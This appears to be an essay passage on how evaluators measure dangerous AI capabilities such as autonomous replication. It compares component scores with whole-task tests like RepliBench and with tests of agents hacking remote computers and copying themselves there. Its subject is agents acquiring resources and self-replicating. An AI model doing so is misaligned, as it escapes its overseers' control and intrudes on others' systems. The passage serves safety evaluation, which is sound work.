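Evaluators often test the components of a dangerous capability because testing the whole would be too risky or expensive. In an early example, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, which they call "autonomous replication and adaptation". In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that looks for early signs of this kind of ability by scoring components of autonomous replication. Readers have to infer from those scores how likely an agent is to complete the whole process.

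Suppose replication needs four components and an agent succeeds at each in 90% of attempts. If combining them adds no difficulty, the agent completes the whole task between 60% and 90% of the time, or 66% if failures are independent. The true figure could be much lower. The best fine-tuned agent on CompWoB performed every easy skill perfectly but failed nearly half of the three-way tasks. The list of components may also be incomplete, as it was for the robot that had never learned a particular placement.

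An agent that passes every component test may therefore still be unable to replicate itself. But passing them all removes one reason to think it can't, and for a dangerous capability that may be enough to justify more precautions.

An agent's failure on one step of a task is reassuring if the agent can't retry the step or complete the task another way, because it then can't complete the task more often than it completes that step. With retries, an agent that succeeds at a step 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. It may also get past the step with help from a person or with a better scaffold. Before treating a failure as reassuring, evaluators would need to allow the retries and help that an agent could get outside the test.

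Tests of whole sequences avoid some of this guesswork. AISI has tested seven language models on long cyberattacks against two simulated computer networks. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, has tested whether agents can hack into remote computers and copy themselves there. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* gives these figures as the success rates of leading models. Copying onto a hacked computer is only part of what Kinniment and colleagues describe, which also includes acquiring resources and adapting to obstacles.

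Such a jump also shows why component scores are useful. If the task had four equally hard, independent steps, an overall success rate of 6% would mean that agents already succeeded at each step about half the time, and a rate of 81% would mean that they succeeded at each step about 95% of the time. Without component scores, an evaluator who saw the 6% might have thought the danger was remote.

Evaluators can learn most by testing the parts and the whole with the same agent. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes close to this in a harmless field, testing whether agents can repeat published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Each of its 39 tasks has three stages, and it scores both the final outcome and 3,128 checkpoints. But the checkpoints don't test each skill on its own, because an agent that collects the wrong data in one stage may fail the next even if it has the skill for it. To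 measure a composition gap, evaluators would also have to run each stage separately, starting from a correct result of the previous stage. They could do the same for self-replication in a sealed network, giving the agent a working copy of whatever the previous step should have produced.
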